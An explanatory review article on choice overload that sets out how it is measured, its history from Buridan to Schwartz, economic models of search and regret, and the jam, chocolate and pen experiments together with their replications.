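# Choice overload: when fewer options improve decisions, and when they do not

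## What choice overload means and how it is measured

Choice overload is any harm to a chooser, or to the act of choosing, that comes from adding options. It is also called overchoice, the tyranny of choice or the paradox of choice. Most experiments on it date from 2000 or later. Typically, a researcher offers one group a few jams, pens or holiday packages, offers another group many, and compares the two groups. In some experiments the larger selection does harm, in some it makes no difference, and in others people do better with more options.

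The press usually treats the question of choice overload as settled. In ABC News' *Cut the number of choices you make each day* (2026), an Associated Press story, the psychologist Barry Schwartz cited "hundreds of studies" and advised readers to limit the number of choices they make. He said that having many options leaves people anxious, indecisive and less happy with what they pick, and that they often make worse decisions too. The South China Morning Post ran the story as *Why more choice is bad for you and how to streamline decision-making* (2026) and wrote in a caption that people with many options often "make worse choices". The Jamaica Gleaner published the same text a day later as *Too many options can overwhelm the brain* (2026). That month, a trade columnist similarly warned marketers in MediaPost's *The End Of Infinite Choice* (2026) that abundance at some point creates friction.

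The term "choice overload" covers two claims, that people with many options feel worse about choosing and that they choose worse. The popular slogan that fewer options make for better choices is about the second claim, but most of the evidence is about the first.

### The view it challenges

Economists use the term "choice set" for the options a person may choose from, and marketing papers use "assortment". On the standard view, adding options cannot hurt anyone who is free to ignore them. Someone who would have chosen mint tea from a shelf of six teas can still choose it after 18 more are added. If he takes one of the new teas instead, he presumably likes it better. Formally, if every option in set A is also in set B, then the best option in B is at least as good as the best option in A.

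Choice overload contradicts this, as *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) points out. It also violates a more specific rule, the regularity axiom, under which adding an option can never raise the probability that people choose an existing one. Buying nothing is an existing option, so if 70 out of 100 shoppers buy nothing when a shop stocks six teas, no more than 70 should buy nothing when it stocks 24. If 90 do, adding teas has made people more likely to buy nothing, which violates the axiom.

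The standard view that shoppers can ignore unwanted options leaves out the time it takes to identify them. A shopper has to read a tea's label, for example, before deciding to ignore that tea.

### Three outcomes, and not choosing at all

A larger set of options can change at least three things: decision quality, satisfaction and effort. Decision quality is how good the chosen option is by a standard that does not depend on the chooser's mood, such as cost, payoff or correctness. Satisfaction is how pleased or confident the chooser reports being with the option. Effort is the time and mental work that choosing takes, measured by timing the choice or by asking the chooser.

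The quality of a choice and the chooser's satisfaction with it can move in opposite directions. Schwartz told ABC News that nobody expected jeans to fit perfectly when the only brands on sale were Lee's and Levi's, but people do now that there are 2,000 kinds. As an invented example, suppose a man visits a shop with two pairs, spends ten minutes, and leaves with jeans 3 centimetres too loose at the waist. He rates his purchase 6 out of 7 because he expected no better. In a shop with 40 pairs, he spends an hour and finds jeans only 1 centimetre too loose. He rates these 5 because he had hoped for a perfect fit and keeps thinking about the pairs he never tried on.

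The larger set led to a better decision as measured by fit, but the shopper himself rated the decision as worse, and it took him fifty minutes. A researcher who asked only about satisfaction would correctly record choice overload, while one who measured only waist fit would, also correctly, record the opposite. Whether the second shop should offer fewer jeans depends on whether a centimetre's improvement in fit is worth the time and mild regret, and an experiment cannot answer that.

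Deferral means choosing nothing, putting the choice off, or staying with a default, which is what a person gets without making an active choice. Whether deferral is harmful depends on the default, though researchers often count it as a harm. A shopper who goes home without jam keeps the money and may not have needed jam much, but an employee who never picks a pension fund loses part of her pay if her employer would have matched her contributions.

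Deferral also makes satisfaction harder to measure. If people can leave without choosing, only those who chose can rate their satisfaction with their choice, and they may be the ones who found choosing easy. Experimenters who want satisfaction ratings therefore usually require everyone to choose. This creates another problem, because the least satisfied participants might not have chosen anything outside the laboratory.

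### What the experiments have measured

Scheibehenne and colleagues collected 50 published and unpublished experiments, which gave them 63 comparisons between a smaller set of options and a larger one. The outcome was satisfaction in 29 of these comparisons. In 28 it was whether people chose at all, or how firmly they held to their choice when offered an exchange. In the remaining six it was how much people consumed, so none of the comparisons measured decision quality.

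A later review also lacks a measure of decision quality. In *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*, Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman (2015) name four measures from earlier research: satisfaction or confidence, regret, deferral, and the likelihood of switching to another option later. They find the four equally powerful and conclude that researchers can use them interchangeably. This helps when comparing satisfaction studies, but it does not justify reading "overload" in such a review as "bad decisions".

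Choice overload experiments tend to neglect decision quality because most of them use food and small consumer goods. These products suit a laboratory budget, but a preference for dark chocolate can't be wrong. To measure quality, researchers need a task in which one option is better regardless of taste, such as choosing between identical insurance cover at different prices or answering a question that has a correct answer.

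### Effect sizes and moderators

Chocolates, pens and mutual funds share no unit, so reviewers convert each result into an effect size. The usual one is Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which expresses how widely individual scores spread around an average. Suppose people who choose from six chocolates rate theirs at 6.0 on a seven-point scale, people who choose from 30 rate theirs at 5.5, and the standard deviation is 1.0 in both groups. Then

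d = (6.0 − 5.5) / 1.0 = 0.5

If the ratings follow a bell curve, about 69% of people offered six chocolates are more satisfied than the average person offered 30. The difference is noticeable, but the two groups overlap heavily.

A positive d means that the larger set did worse, and a negative d means that it did better. For outcomes where a high score is bad, such as regret or minutes spent, the subtraction is reversed so that the sign keeps its meaning. Yes-or-no outcomes fit the same scale if, for example, a purchase scores 1 and no purchase scores 0. If 40 people in 100 buy from the small set and 20 in 100 buy from the large one, the averages differ by 0.2 and the standard deviation is about 0.45, so d is also about 0.45.

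The sign of an effect depends on a judgement about which outcomes count as worse. Scheibehenne and colleagues treat higher consumption as a result in favour of variety, though a dietician might treat it as the opposite. All six consumption results in their collection come from jelly-bean experiments that Kahn and Wansink published in 2004. In one of these, people took far more from an organised display of 24 kinds than from one of six. Scheibehenne and colleagues enter this result as −1.89, the strongest in favour of variety in their data, although it rests on only 18 people.

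The effect size d also can't be used to determine how many options are too many, because it compares only two set sizes. In this collection, the smaller sets averaged seven options and the larger ones 34, but the sizes varied widely. One experiment compared 60 wallpapers with 300, and another compared three products with ten, so the first experiment's "small" set was six times the size of the second's "large" one. Researchers haven't agreed on a number at which overload begins. Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper, who ran the best-known early experiments, required only that the larger set be reasonably large but not unusual in ordinary life.

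A moderator is a condition that changes the size or direction of an effect. Schwartz gave the Associated Press an example, saying that car enthusiasts happily work through a nearly unlimited range of cars but would not feel that way about jam. In Alexander Chernev's 2003 chocolate experiments, the moderator was whether people already had an ideal chocolate in mind. A set of 16 did better than a set of four among people who did (d = −0.36) and worse among people who did not (d = 0.72). The average of the two, 0.18, matches neither group. When a moderator is this strong, the average effect across studies depends partly on which kind of people the researchers recruited.

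### From Buridan to Schwartz

Histories of choice overload tend to begin with a donkey that puts off choosing between two equally tempting piles of hay. Scheibehenne and colleagues credit the idea to the fourteenth-century French philosopher Jean Buridan, but the donkey appears nowhere in his writings, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Buridan*, and versions of the puzzle go back at least to Aristotle. Buridan argued that the will can defer a choice when the goodness of an alternative is uncertain, provided that the intellect judges it good to consider the matter further. Later critics, who thought it absurd to locate freedom in doing nothing, probably invented the starving donkey to parody this view. Buridan viewed deferral more favourably than do most modern researchers on choice overload, who count it as a harm.

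The donkey faces a tie between two options, which is a different problem from having many options. Psychologists who studied difficult choices in the middle of the twentieth century were still mostly concerned with ties. In 1944, Miller reported experiments in which giving up one attractive thing to get another led to conflict and procrastination. In the 1950s, Lewin and then Festinger proposed that such conflict grows as the options become more alike.

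The number of options became part of the theory in 1970, when the psychiatrist Lipowski published *The Conflict of Buridan's Ass or Some Dilemmas of Affluence* in the *American Journal of Psychiatry*. Lipowski (1970) argued that rich societies surround people with more attractive things than they can pursue, and that being drawn to incompatible things creates an inner conflict with widespread effects on behaviour and mental health. In his account, more options led to more conflict, and with it confusion, anxiety and an inability to choose. He meant the theory to describe affluent life as a whole, including much more than shopping.

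Two months earlier, Alvin Toffler had named the problem in *Future Shock* (1970). Toffler argued that early mass production made identical goods because variety was expensive, but that automation would make variety nearly free and manufacturers would supply it. As evidence, Toffler cited the number of soaps and detergents on American grocery shelves, which had risen from 65 in 1950 to 200 in 1963. Ford promoted its Mustang as a car that the buyer designed, and one computer expert had counted 25 million possible versions of a new family sports car. Toffler complained from experience that car buyers now needed days of shopping and reading just to learn what was on offer.

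Toffler used "overchoice" for the point at which the complexity of deciding cancels the advantages of diversity. Taken strictly, that point lies well past the one where an extra option first does harm. A buyer could be worse off with 50 models than with 20 but still better off than with one, which would not yet be overchoice. The only harm in the car example is the effort of choosing; it doesn't cover whether people ended up with bad cars or disliked the ones they bought. Readers took away something more dramatic. The Kirkus Reviews reviewer singled out "a paralyzing diversity" as the most frightening fact of Toffler's future.

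The experimental work began in earnest thirty years later, when Iyengar and Lepper found that shoppers who saw 24 jams bought one far less often than shoppers who saw six. Schwartz built on that result in *The Paradox of Choice: Why More Is Less* (2004). He mainly argues that having more options makes people less happy, less confident in their decisions and more prone to regret. According to World Politics & History's *The paradox of choice* (2026), the idea for the book came from a trip to the Gap in the late 1990s, when Schwartz went to replace a pair of jeans and was offered a choice of fits, flies and washes.

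Schwartz thinks some people suffer more from choice overload than others. Maximizers want the best option, so they have a reason to inspect them all. Satisficers (Herbert Simon's term) take the first option that meets their standard for good enough. A maximizer may well buy better jeans than a satisficer, but she will also have more rejected pairs to think about.

The newsletter calls the idea "one of psychology's greatest insights into the modern world", and readers understandably recognise themselves in it. But regret and lost confidence concern how satisfied people are with their choices. To support the further claim that people also make worse decisions, Schwartz told the Associated Press that more options suggest more potentially bad outcomes. This is a reason to expect people to feel nervous about choosing, but it doesn't explain why they would choose badly, because a longer list usually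 contains more good outcomes as well.

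## Why extra options could help or harm

In a simple case, it is possible to calculate how much a longer list helps. Suppose that each option's value is a random number between 0 and 1, with every number equally likely, and that the values are independent of one another. A chooser who can see at a glance which option is best takes the highest of n such numbers. The chance that all n fall below some level x is xⁿ, so the best one is worth, on average,

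1 − ∫₀¹ xⁿ dx = n / (n + 1)

If option values are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, a single option is worth 0.5 on average, the best of six is worth 0.857, and the best of 24 is worth 0.960. The first five extra options therefore add 0.357, and the next 18 add only 0.103. Horrace, Huang and Perloff (2009) estimated demand for soft drinks with a model that also assumes independent uniform values, and concluded that shoppers would gain if grocery stores stocked more varieties.

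### The cost of looking

Most options take some effort to inspect. Suppose that each inspection costs 0.01 on the same scale. Inspecting an nth option raises the expected value of the best one by

n / (n + 1) − (n − 1) / n = 1 / (n(n + 1))

The ninth inspection adds 1/90, or about 0.011, which is slightly more than the 0.01 deducted for each inspection. The tenth adds only 1/110, or about 0.009. A chooser who settles on a number in advance should therefore inspect nine options, for a net value of 0.90 − 0.09 = 0.81. Inspecting all 24 would net only 0.72, which is less than the 0.797 from inspecting all of a set of six.

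This apparent choice overload arises only if someone makes her inspect every option. With 24 options on the shelf, she can inspect nine, ignore the other 15 and net 0.81, which is still better than 0.797. She would net the same from a shelf of a thousand. Inspection costs explain why extra options stop helping, but not why they would do harm. Dean, Ravindran and Stoye (2024) point out in *A Better Test of Choice Overload* that theories of limited attention face the same difficulty: they have to explain why an overloaded person does not simply ignore some of the options.

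She can do even better by deciding after each option whether to look at another. The best rule is to stop at the first option worth at least z, the value at which the expected gain from one more look equals the 0.01 she loses by looking. Solving (1 − z)² / 2 = 0.01 gives a z of about 0.859. With this rule, she nets an average of about 0.81 from six options and 0.86 from 24.

De Lara and Dean (2024) prove a general version of this result in *Rational Choice Overload*. If each inspection costs the same and the chooser knows the range of quality to expect, adding options can never make her more likely to stay with the default. If she rejects the default in a small set, she must have judged it not good enough to stop searching and then found something better. That option is also in the larger set, and she will keep searching until she finds it or another that satisfies her.

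The proof does not cover a chooser who decides in advance how many options to inspect. Suppose a shop stocks nine jams, only one of which she likes enough to buy. She tastes all nine and buys that one. The shop then adds 15 jams that she dislikes. She still tastes nine, now picked at random from the 24, so she finds the one she likes only 37.5% of the time and leaves without jam on most visits.

Fatigue can have the same effect, because if each tasting is more tiring than the last, going home eventually looks good enough. Learning can too, since someone who tastes three bad jams in an unfamiliar shop may reasonably conclude that the shop is bad and leave, even though the fourth jam was excellent. All of these cases depend on the added options being worse than the original ones. If the 15 new jams had been as good on average as the first nine, nine tastings would have served her as well as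 before. A theory needs a further assumption to explain how extra options of ordinary quality could do harm.

### Regret

Extra options could harm people by making them think about what they gave up. In *Anticipating Regret*, Sarver (2008) assumes that people foresee regret and subtract it from the value of a menu. Regret equals the gap in value between the option that turns out to be best and the option chosen, multiplied by a constant K that measures how strongly the person feels regret.

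In Sarver's example, a diner has to order before she knows which dish she will enjoy. There is an equal chance that beef would give her 4 units of enjoyment and chicken 1, or that beef would give her 2 and chicken 4, so beef is worth 3 on average and chicken 2.5. At a restaurant that serves only one dish, she has no alternative to regret, and the visit is worth that dish's full average. At a restaurant that serves both, she still orders beef, but half the time she gets 2 units less than chicken would have given her. Her average shortfall is 1 unit, so the visit is worth 3 − K, where K is the value she loses to regret per unit of shortfall. If K is 1.5, the visit is worth 1.5, less than a visit to either one-dish restaurant.

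She eats the same beef at both restaurants. In this model, the dish with the highest expected enjoyment always has the lowest expected regret, so regret lowers satisfaction without leading anyone to choose a worse dish. Regret also gives her a reason to prefer the beef restaurant when she books a table.

Sarver's model does not explain why people leave a shop without buying anything, because they can regret that choice too. *Choice overload and asymmetric regret* (Buturak and Evren, 2017) explains such deferral by assuming that people anticipate regret over ordinary options, as in Sarver's model, but never over the default. Suppose that the diner could stay at home, which is always worth 2. If beef is the only dish, going out is worth 3, so she goes. If the restaurant adds chicken, going out is worth 1.5, so she stays at home. The assumption seems plausible for a shopper who walks past a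 jam stand, but less so for an employee who never joined a pension scheme and finds out years later what it would have paid.

Regret can also affect how people search. Irons and Hepburn (2007), in *Regret theory and the tyranny of choice*, added regret to three models of search and found that, beyond a threshold number, each additional option makes people who experience regret worse off. Auster and Che (2025), in *Pandora's Box Reopened*, consider someone who has no idea of the odds and chooses the search rule that minimizes her largest possible regret. Her worst case is that there is no good option, or that the only one is in the last place she would look.

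Adding options can then stop a shopper from searching at all. If a prize is worth 1 and each inspection costs 0.1, working through the model suggests that she should begin searching six options with a probability of 0.72. With 24 options, finding a single prize by searching in random order would take 12.5 inspections on average. That would cost 1.25, more than the prize is worth, so she never begins. She may be quite sure that there is something good on the shelf, but she gives up because she doesn't know where to start. Auster and Che conclude that a seller could bring her back by recommending a starting point, without removing any options.

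In their model, the probability of a purchase first rises with the number of options, because a larger set is more likely to contain something the shopper wants. It later falls as more people decline to search.

### What the menu reveals

A shopper can also infer from the size of a range how popular its varieties are on average. In *Contextual Inference in Markets*, Kamenica (2008) assumes that a shop knows which varieties are popular and that some of its customers don't know which would suit them. A shop with room for only a few varieties stocks the most popular ones, so the average popularity of its varieties falls as the range grows.

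For example, suppose 40% of people like strawberry jam, 30% like raspberry, 20% like apricot and 10% like quince. A tourist who knows nothing about jam picks a jar at random. In a shop that stocks only strawberry and raspberry, she has a 35% chance of liking it. In a shop with all four, her chance is 25%. If a jar is worth its price only when that chance is above 30%, she buys in the first shop but not in the second. Neither decision is a mistake. A local who knows he likes quince does better in the second shop.

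On this account, the small range helps because somebody who knew the market chose it. The effect should disappear if the tourist learns that the shop chose its two jams at random.

### Search that cannot be aimed

Kuksov and Villas-Boas (2009), in *When More Alternatives Lead to Less Choice*, also start from a seller who chooses the range deliberately. Their shoppers know their own tastes but can't tell which product is which without inspecting it. Tastes and products both lie on a line from 0 to 1, which could be a scale from tart to sweet. A shopper at x who inspects m products and takes the one at z gets

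v − t|x − z| − mc

where v is the value of a perfect match, t is the cost of a poor fit and c is the cost of each inspection. The seller spaces its products evenly to cover the whole line, and shoppers know this.

With t = 1 and c = 0.05, the average combined loss from poor fit and inspection is 0.25 when the shop sells one jam, 0.173 with two and 0.164 with three. With an unlimited range it is 0.252, slightly worse than with one. Two jams are easy to search because a shopper who finds the first too sweet knows that the other is the tart one. When there are hundreds, she learns almost nothing about where to find a better jam by rejecting one. A shopper who values jam at less than her expected loss leaves without tasting anything.

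The best number of jams depends on the shopper's taste. With these costs, if a shop can stock one, two or three jams, shoppers whose taste is within 0.15 of the middle of the scale do best with one, because a shop that stocks only one jam will stock one close to their taste. Shoppers more than about 0.31 from the middle do best with three.

This result depends on the even spacing. Kuksov and Villas-Boas find that more products are always better, as in the calculation with uniform values, if the products sit at independent random points on the line and shoppers can stop whenever they like. Nocke and Rey also find that fewer consumers start searching as a seller's product line grows. In their model, a seller that can guide consumers with recommendations may still profit from keeping the guidance somewhat vague.

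### Limits on processing

The explanations so far concern what people expect before or during a search. Madadi Asl, Hajian and colleagues (2024, revised 2026), in *Information, entropy and the paradox of choice*, look instead at how clearly a person prefers some options to others. They describe a person's preferences by the probability of her picking each option, and measure satisfaction by

I = log₂ N − H

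where N is the number of options and H is the entropy of those probabilities, a measure of how evenly they are spread. If she is equally likely to pick any option, I is zero. If she is certain of her favourite, H is zero and I is as high as it can be.

In Madadi Asl and colleagues' illustration, a person facing six options picks her favourite with probability 0.77, and I is 1.33. Facing 12, she picks it with probability 0.14, and I is almost zero. They chose these probabilities themselves. A person who remained certain of her favourite would score 2.58 with six options and 4.58 with 24, so by this measure she would become more satisfied as the set grew. To make satisfaction decline, they assume that people can evaluate only a certain number of options, and that options beyond this limit make them less likely to pick the favourite. The formula does not explain why she would give any weight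 to options she has not examined.

They also ran an experiment in which 240 students, in six groups of 40, looked at pictures of between four and 24 mugs. Students with more mugs reported more confusion and felt more overwhelmed. Satisfaction was highest in the group with 12, as was the value of I that the researchers calculated from the students' ratings of the mugs. This gives the model some support, but the researchers measured satisfaction by asking students whether they would buy the mug they had ranked first, which is closer to confidence than to pleasure. The students also had to rate and sort every mug, so they were like the chooser who has to inspect all 24 options, the one case in which the time and effort of inspection are enough on their own to cause harm.

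### Where the predictions differ

Having to spend the same effort inspecting each option cannot by itself make a larger set harmful. The other explanations all allow for some harm, but of different kinds.

| Explanation | Decision quality | Satisfaction | Deferral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant inspection cost, known range of quality | Rises, then levels off | No separate prediction | Never rises |
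| Fatigue, or learning from poor options | Falls if good options go unseen | No separate prediction | Rises, partway through the search |
| Regret (Sarver) | Does not fall | Falls | Does not rise, but people may avoid the larger menu |
| Regret with the default exempt (Buturak and Evren) | Falls if the default is inferior | Falls | Rises |
| Worst-case regret (Auster and Che) | Falls if good options go unseen | No separate prediction | Rises, before any inspection |
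| Inference from the menu (Kamenica) | Falls for uninformed choosers | No separate prediction | Rises, before any inspection |
| Search that cannot be aimed (Kuksov and Villas-Boas) | Fit improves at first | No separate prediction | Falls, then rises, before any inspection |
| Limited processing (Madadi Asl and colleagues) | No prediction | Rises, then falls | No prediction |

An experimenter who records only whether people bought something can't distinguish between most of these explanations. Recording when people gave up is more informative. In the model of Kuksov and Villas-Boas, nobody who has started searching leaves without buying, because rejecting a bad option raises the average quality of those that remain. In the learning model, a bad option suggests that the rest are bad too, so people do leave partway through.

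De Lara and Dean recorded this with 621 people recruited online. Each option was a sum written in words, such as a string of additions and subtractions, and was worth as many points as its answer. Participants could keep a default worth six points or uncover other options one at a time, in a fixed order, with a delay of about three seconds after each. There were 1, 10, 15 or 20 other options. About half the participants knew that each set came from either a good or a bad distribution, so they could learn something about the rest of the set from the first few sums. The others knew that every set came from the same distribution.

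Participants kept the default more often in larger sets. Most of this overload came from people who started searching but stopped before they reached anything better than the default. Participants were more likely to keep the default when the first better option came late in the order, or when the sums they had already seen suggested the set was bad. Overload was weaker among those who had nothing to learn from earlier sums. Fatigue and learning both seem to have contributed. People's decisions to stop also depended on the values they had seen, so they cannot have simply followed a number of inspections fixed in advance.

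This is good evidence that overload can arise during search, without regret or suspicion of the seller. It is weaker evidence against Kamenica's explanation as an account of shopping, because the participants knew how the experimenters had put the sets together and so had nothing to infer from their size. Kuksov and Villas-Boas propose a more direct test that varies whether people believe a seller chose the range strategically. If overload comes from what people infer from the range, it should shrink when they believe nobody planned the range, while fatigue would stay the same.

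### Curation and reduction

A shorter list can also lead to better results without changing how people choose. For example, suppose an employer offers four insurance plans with identical cover that cost 0, 100, 600 and 900 dollars a year more than the cheapest. An employee who picks at random overpays by 400 dollars a year on average. If the employer removes the two most expensive plans, an employee who still picks at random overpays by an average of 50 dollars.

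The employer's action is curation, which means removing options because they are judged poor. Removing options at random has different effects. If the employer had removed two plans at random, the random chooser would still waste 400 dollars on average, because each plan is equally likely to remain. An expert who always finds the cheapest plan wastes nothing with all four plans or after curation. After a random reduction, she wastes 133 dollars on average, because half the time the cheapest plan has been removed.

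To find out whether people choose better from a short list, a researcher therefore has to compare their choices with random ones. Suppose that employees waste an average of 250 dollars when they choose among four plans, and 50 dollars when their employer offers only the two good ones. The shorter list saves them 200 dollars. But they do 150 dollars better than a random chooser with four plans and no better with two, so the improvement comes entirely from the employer's knowledge of which plans are good.

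People seem to want short lists for both reasons. Salgado (2006), in *Choosing to Have Less Choice*, distinguished between wanting fewer options because a small set carries information about which are good, and wanting fewer because considering each one takes effort, even when the small set carries no information. Her laboratory experiment found strong support for both, and the effects persisted as participants gained experience with the task. Any short list will satisfy a person who wants less to think about, but a person who relies on the list for information needs it to have been chosen well. If the employer misjudged the four plans and removed the two cheapest, the random chooser's average waste would rise from 400 dollars to 750.

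## The first experiments and the attempts to repeat them

Iyengar and Lepper published three experiments in 2000, and most later work on choice overload builds on them or tries to repeat them. In each, some people had six options and others had 24 or 30.

### Jams

On two consecutive Saturdays, the researchers set up a tasting table near the entrance of Draeger's, an upscale grocer in California. The table held either six or 24 jams made by Wilkin & Sons, and the researchers switched between the two displays every hour. They left out the most common flavours so that shoppers could not just pick an old favourite. Anyone who stopped could taste the jams and received a coupon for a dollar off any jam of that brand. The jars for sale were on the shop's regular jam shelf, and the researchers could tell from each redeemed coupon which display the buyer had seen.

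| | Six jams | 24 jams |
|---|---|---|
| Shoppers who passed the table | 260 | 242 |
| Shoppers who stopped | 104 (40%) | 145 (60%) |
| Shoppers who bought jam | 31 | 4 |
| Buyers as a share of those who stopped | 30% | 3% |
| Buyers as a share of those who passed | 12% | 1.7% |

Most accounts of the experiment quote only the purchase rates among shoppers who stopped, which were 30% at the smaller display and 3% at the larger. Among everyone who walked past, the purchase rate was still about seven times as high for the smaller display. Columbia Business School, where Iyengar teaches, has put the ratio at more than six to one after allowing for the larger display's popularity. The effect size shrinks more than the ratio, from 0.77 to about 0.4, because the gap between the groups falls from 27 percentage points to 10.

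Comparing purchase rates among all passers-by is fairer than comparing them only among those who stopped. The hour determined which display shoppers passed, but the display itself influenced whether they stopped. Iyengar and Lepper suggested that 24 jams "may have aroused the curiosity of otherwise uninterested passers-by", who would have had little intention of buying any. But curiosity cannot explain the whole difference in purchase rates among those who stopped. If the larger display had drawn only 40% of passers-by, as the smaller one did, about 97 people would have stopped. Even if those 97 had included all four buyers, only 4% would have bought jam.

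Other things changed along with the number of jams. The larger display drew a bigger crowd, which may have left each visitor with less time and attention. The smaller display always had the same six jams, chosen to include the most attractive, the least attractive and some in between, based on ratings from students who had judged the flavours by name. If those ratings were a poor guide to what shoppers liked, the six could have been unusually good.

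It is also unclear whether shoppers decided to buy before or after they reached the shelf. Draeger's stocked about 314 jams, so a shopper who had seen only six at the table still had to find her jar among all the others. The experiment works as intended only if she had decided to buy before she got there. Iyengar and Lepper did not record which jams people bought, so nobody can check when they decided.

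### Chocolates and essays

The chocolate experiment had tighter controls. Sixty-seven people each chose one Godiva chocolate to taste, from either six or 30. The researchers divided the 30 chocolates into five sets of six and rotated the sets, so the smaller selection could not do better just because it happened to contain the best chocolates.

On seven-point scales, people who chose from 30 chocolates enjoyed choosing more than people who chose from six (6.0 against 4.7), but found it more difficult (4.5 against 3.3) and more frustrating (3.1 against 2.2). They were also less satisfied with the chocolate they ate (5.5 against 6.3). At the end, participants could take their payment in money or as a box of Godiva chocolates. Of those who had chosen from six, 48% took the box, compared with 12% of those who had chosen from 30. The effect sizes were about 1.0 for satisfaction and 0.88 for taking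 the box.

Scheibehenne and colleagues group the second of these results with measures of whether people choose at all. But people who took the box did not have to choose among chocolates again, so declining it did not help them avoid a choice. Whether they took the box may simply reflect how much they had liked the chocolate they had just eaten.

In the essay experiment, students in a social psychology course could write a short essay for extra credit. Of the 70 students who received a list of six topics, 74% handed one in, compared with 60% of the 123 who received 30 topics. The effect size was about 0.3, much smaller than in the other two experiments, and the difference barely met the usual standard for statistical significance. The essays from the six-topic group also earned slightly higher marks.

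Those marks come closer to an objective measure of quality than anything in the jam or chocolate experiments, but they measure how well students wrote rather than how well they chose a topic. They also cover only the students who handed something in, so if the 30-topic list mostly put off weaker students, the marks understate the harm it did.

### Experiments that found a peak in the middle

Comparing six options with 24 cannot show what happens at numbers in between. Shah and Wolford (2007) offered people black pens at a reduced price and varied the number of kinds from two to 20, in steps of two. Among people who saw two to six kinds, 46% bought a pen. The share rose to 70% among those who saw eight to 14, and fell to 33% among those who saw 16 to 20. Wolford told the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS, 2007) that sales peaked at ten kinds, and that he would expect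 the peak to come at fewer kinds for more complex goods.

Only about ten people saw each number of pens, which is too few to locate a peak. If seven out of ten people buy, the true purchase rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 93%. The overall rise and fall in purchase rates is based on larger groups, so it is more believable than a peak at ten pens.

When results rise and then fall as the number of options grows, the effect size depends on which set sizes a reviewer compares. Scheibehenne and colleagues compared sets of six to 12 pens with sets of 14 to 20 and recorded an effect size of 0.77. They had deliberately chosen comparisons that would bring out any overload. Comparing the three smallest sets with the three largest gives about 0.27. Comparing the three smallest with the middle four gives about −0.48, which clearly favours more options.

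Reutskaja and Hogarth (2005), in *Satisfaction in choice as a function of the number of alternatives*, expected satisfaction to peak at an intermediate number of options, because the benefits of variety level off while the burden of choosing keeps growing. In their gift-box experiments, people in Spain, Ukraine and Belarus looked at sketches of five, ten, 15 or 30 boxes on a screen and said which they would buy for a friend's present. Satisfaction was highest with ten boxes in Spain and with 15 in Ukraine and Belarus. The difficulty of choosing kept rising with the number of boxes.

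In this work, people with ten boxes to choose from were more satisfied than people with 30, with an effect size of 0.68, but they were also more satisfied than people with five. IESE Business School's *Choice* (2009) presented the work as showing that fewer choices bring more satisfaction, which fits only the first comparison. The choice was hypothetical, and the result has not held up consistently. A later gift-box experiment with 60 people, from Reutskaja's 2008 thesis, found no reliable difference between ten boxes and 30.

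### The repetitions

Scheibehenne (2008), in *The Effect of Having Too Much Choice*, wanted to study the causes of overload, so he needed an experiment that reliably produced it. He started with the jams because the original effect was so large. He worked in an upscale Berlin shop that stocked 280 jams, and used a brand of 24 exotic flavours that only this shop sold. As in California, he ran the table on two Saturdays and switched between six and 24 jams every hour.

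Of the 504 people who stopped, 33% bought jam after seeing six kinds and 32% after seeing 24. The effect size was 0.02. Shoppers did respond to other conditions, since 46% of them bought jam on the first Saturday, when the coupon was worth one euro, and 24% on the second, when it was worth half a euro and the shop was busier. Both Berlin groups bought about as often as the Californians who had seen six jams. The 3% purchase rate in California is therefore the result that needs explaining, because there is little sign that a small display gave sales an unusual boost.

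The larger display did not attract more people in Berlin either. Each display was on the table for the same number of hours, and 265 people stopped at the one with six jams, compared with 239 at the one with 24.

Scheibehenne also recorded what people tasted and bought. Among buyers who had seen six jams, 39% bought one they had tasted and 43% bought one they had seen on the table but not tasted. The remaining 19% bought one that had not been on the table, so they must have made at least part of their decision at the shelf.

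The Berlin shop attracts tourists, who might enjoy a large selection more than people doing their weekly shopping. Scheibehenne therefore ran a similar experiment with Spanish red wines at an organic grocer in a residential area. Of 280 people who stopped, 35% bought wine after seeing three bottles and 38% after seeing 12. Twelve wines may be too few to overload anyone. But 30 of the 48 buyers who had seen three bottles bought a wine that was not among them, which suggests that the number of wines on a tasting table has only a limited influence on what people buy.

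He then repeated the chocolate experiment in the laboratory with jelly beans. The 66 participants chose from six or 30 flavours. As in the original, people with more options found the choice harder, more frustrating and more enjoyable. But they were no less satisfied with the bean they ate, rating it 6.7 on a nine-point scale, compared with 6.2 for people with six options, and they reported no more regret. Afterwards, 26 of the 33 people offered 30 flavours went to an office three floors up to collect a free box of jelly beans, compared with 21 of the 33 offered six.

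With 66 people, the experiment had more than an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original. It would have missed an effect of 0.3 about two-thirds of the time.

Greifeneder (2008) used exotic chocolates, as Iyengar and Lepper had. Eighty people chose from either six or 30, and the result slightly but not reliably favoured the larger set.

In the largest chocolate experiment, reported in *No Such Thing as Too Much Chocolate*, Moser, Phelan and colleagues (2017) asked 611 people online to select a gourmet chocolate bar from 12, 24, 40, 50, 60 or 72 options. They concluded that the number of options probably had little or no effect on satisfaction. Because their smallest set had 12 bars, they could have missed a fall in satisfaction between six and 12. But if satisfaction keeps falling as options are added, people choosing from 72 bars should have been noticeably less satisfied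 than those choosing from 12.

Scheibehenne and Greifeneder ran their experiments before psychologists commonly preregistered their work by publishing their study and analysis plans before collecting data. In 2024, Peer Community In Registered Reports, which reviews such plans, approved one by Chan and Feldman to repeat experiments on the "lure of choice", the tendency to be drawn to an option because it leads to further choices. This effect differs from choice overload because it concerns whether people seek out larger sets, not whether larger sets harm them.

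### Why the results differ

The table gives the effect size for each original experiment and its closest repetitions, with a 95% range calculated from the number of participants. A positive effect size means the larger set did worse. The chocolate and jelly-bean figures are for taking or collecting sweets, or a similar measure of choice, not satisfaction.

| Experiment | Options | People | d | 95% range |
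|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jams, California | 6 or 24 | 249 | 0.77 | 0.5 to 1.0 |
| Jams, Berlin | 6 or 24 | 504 | 0.02 | −0.2 to 0.2 |
| Wines, Berlin | 3 or 12 | 280 | −0.08 | −0.3 to 0.2 |
| Godiva chocolates | 6 or 30 | 67 | 0.88 | 0.4 to 1.4 |
| Jelly beans, Berlin | 6 or 30 | 66 | −0.27 | −0.8 to 0.2 |
| Greifeneder's chocolates | 6 or 30 | 80 | −0.20 | −0.6 to 0.2 |

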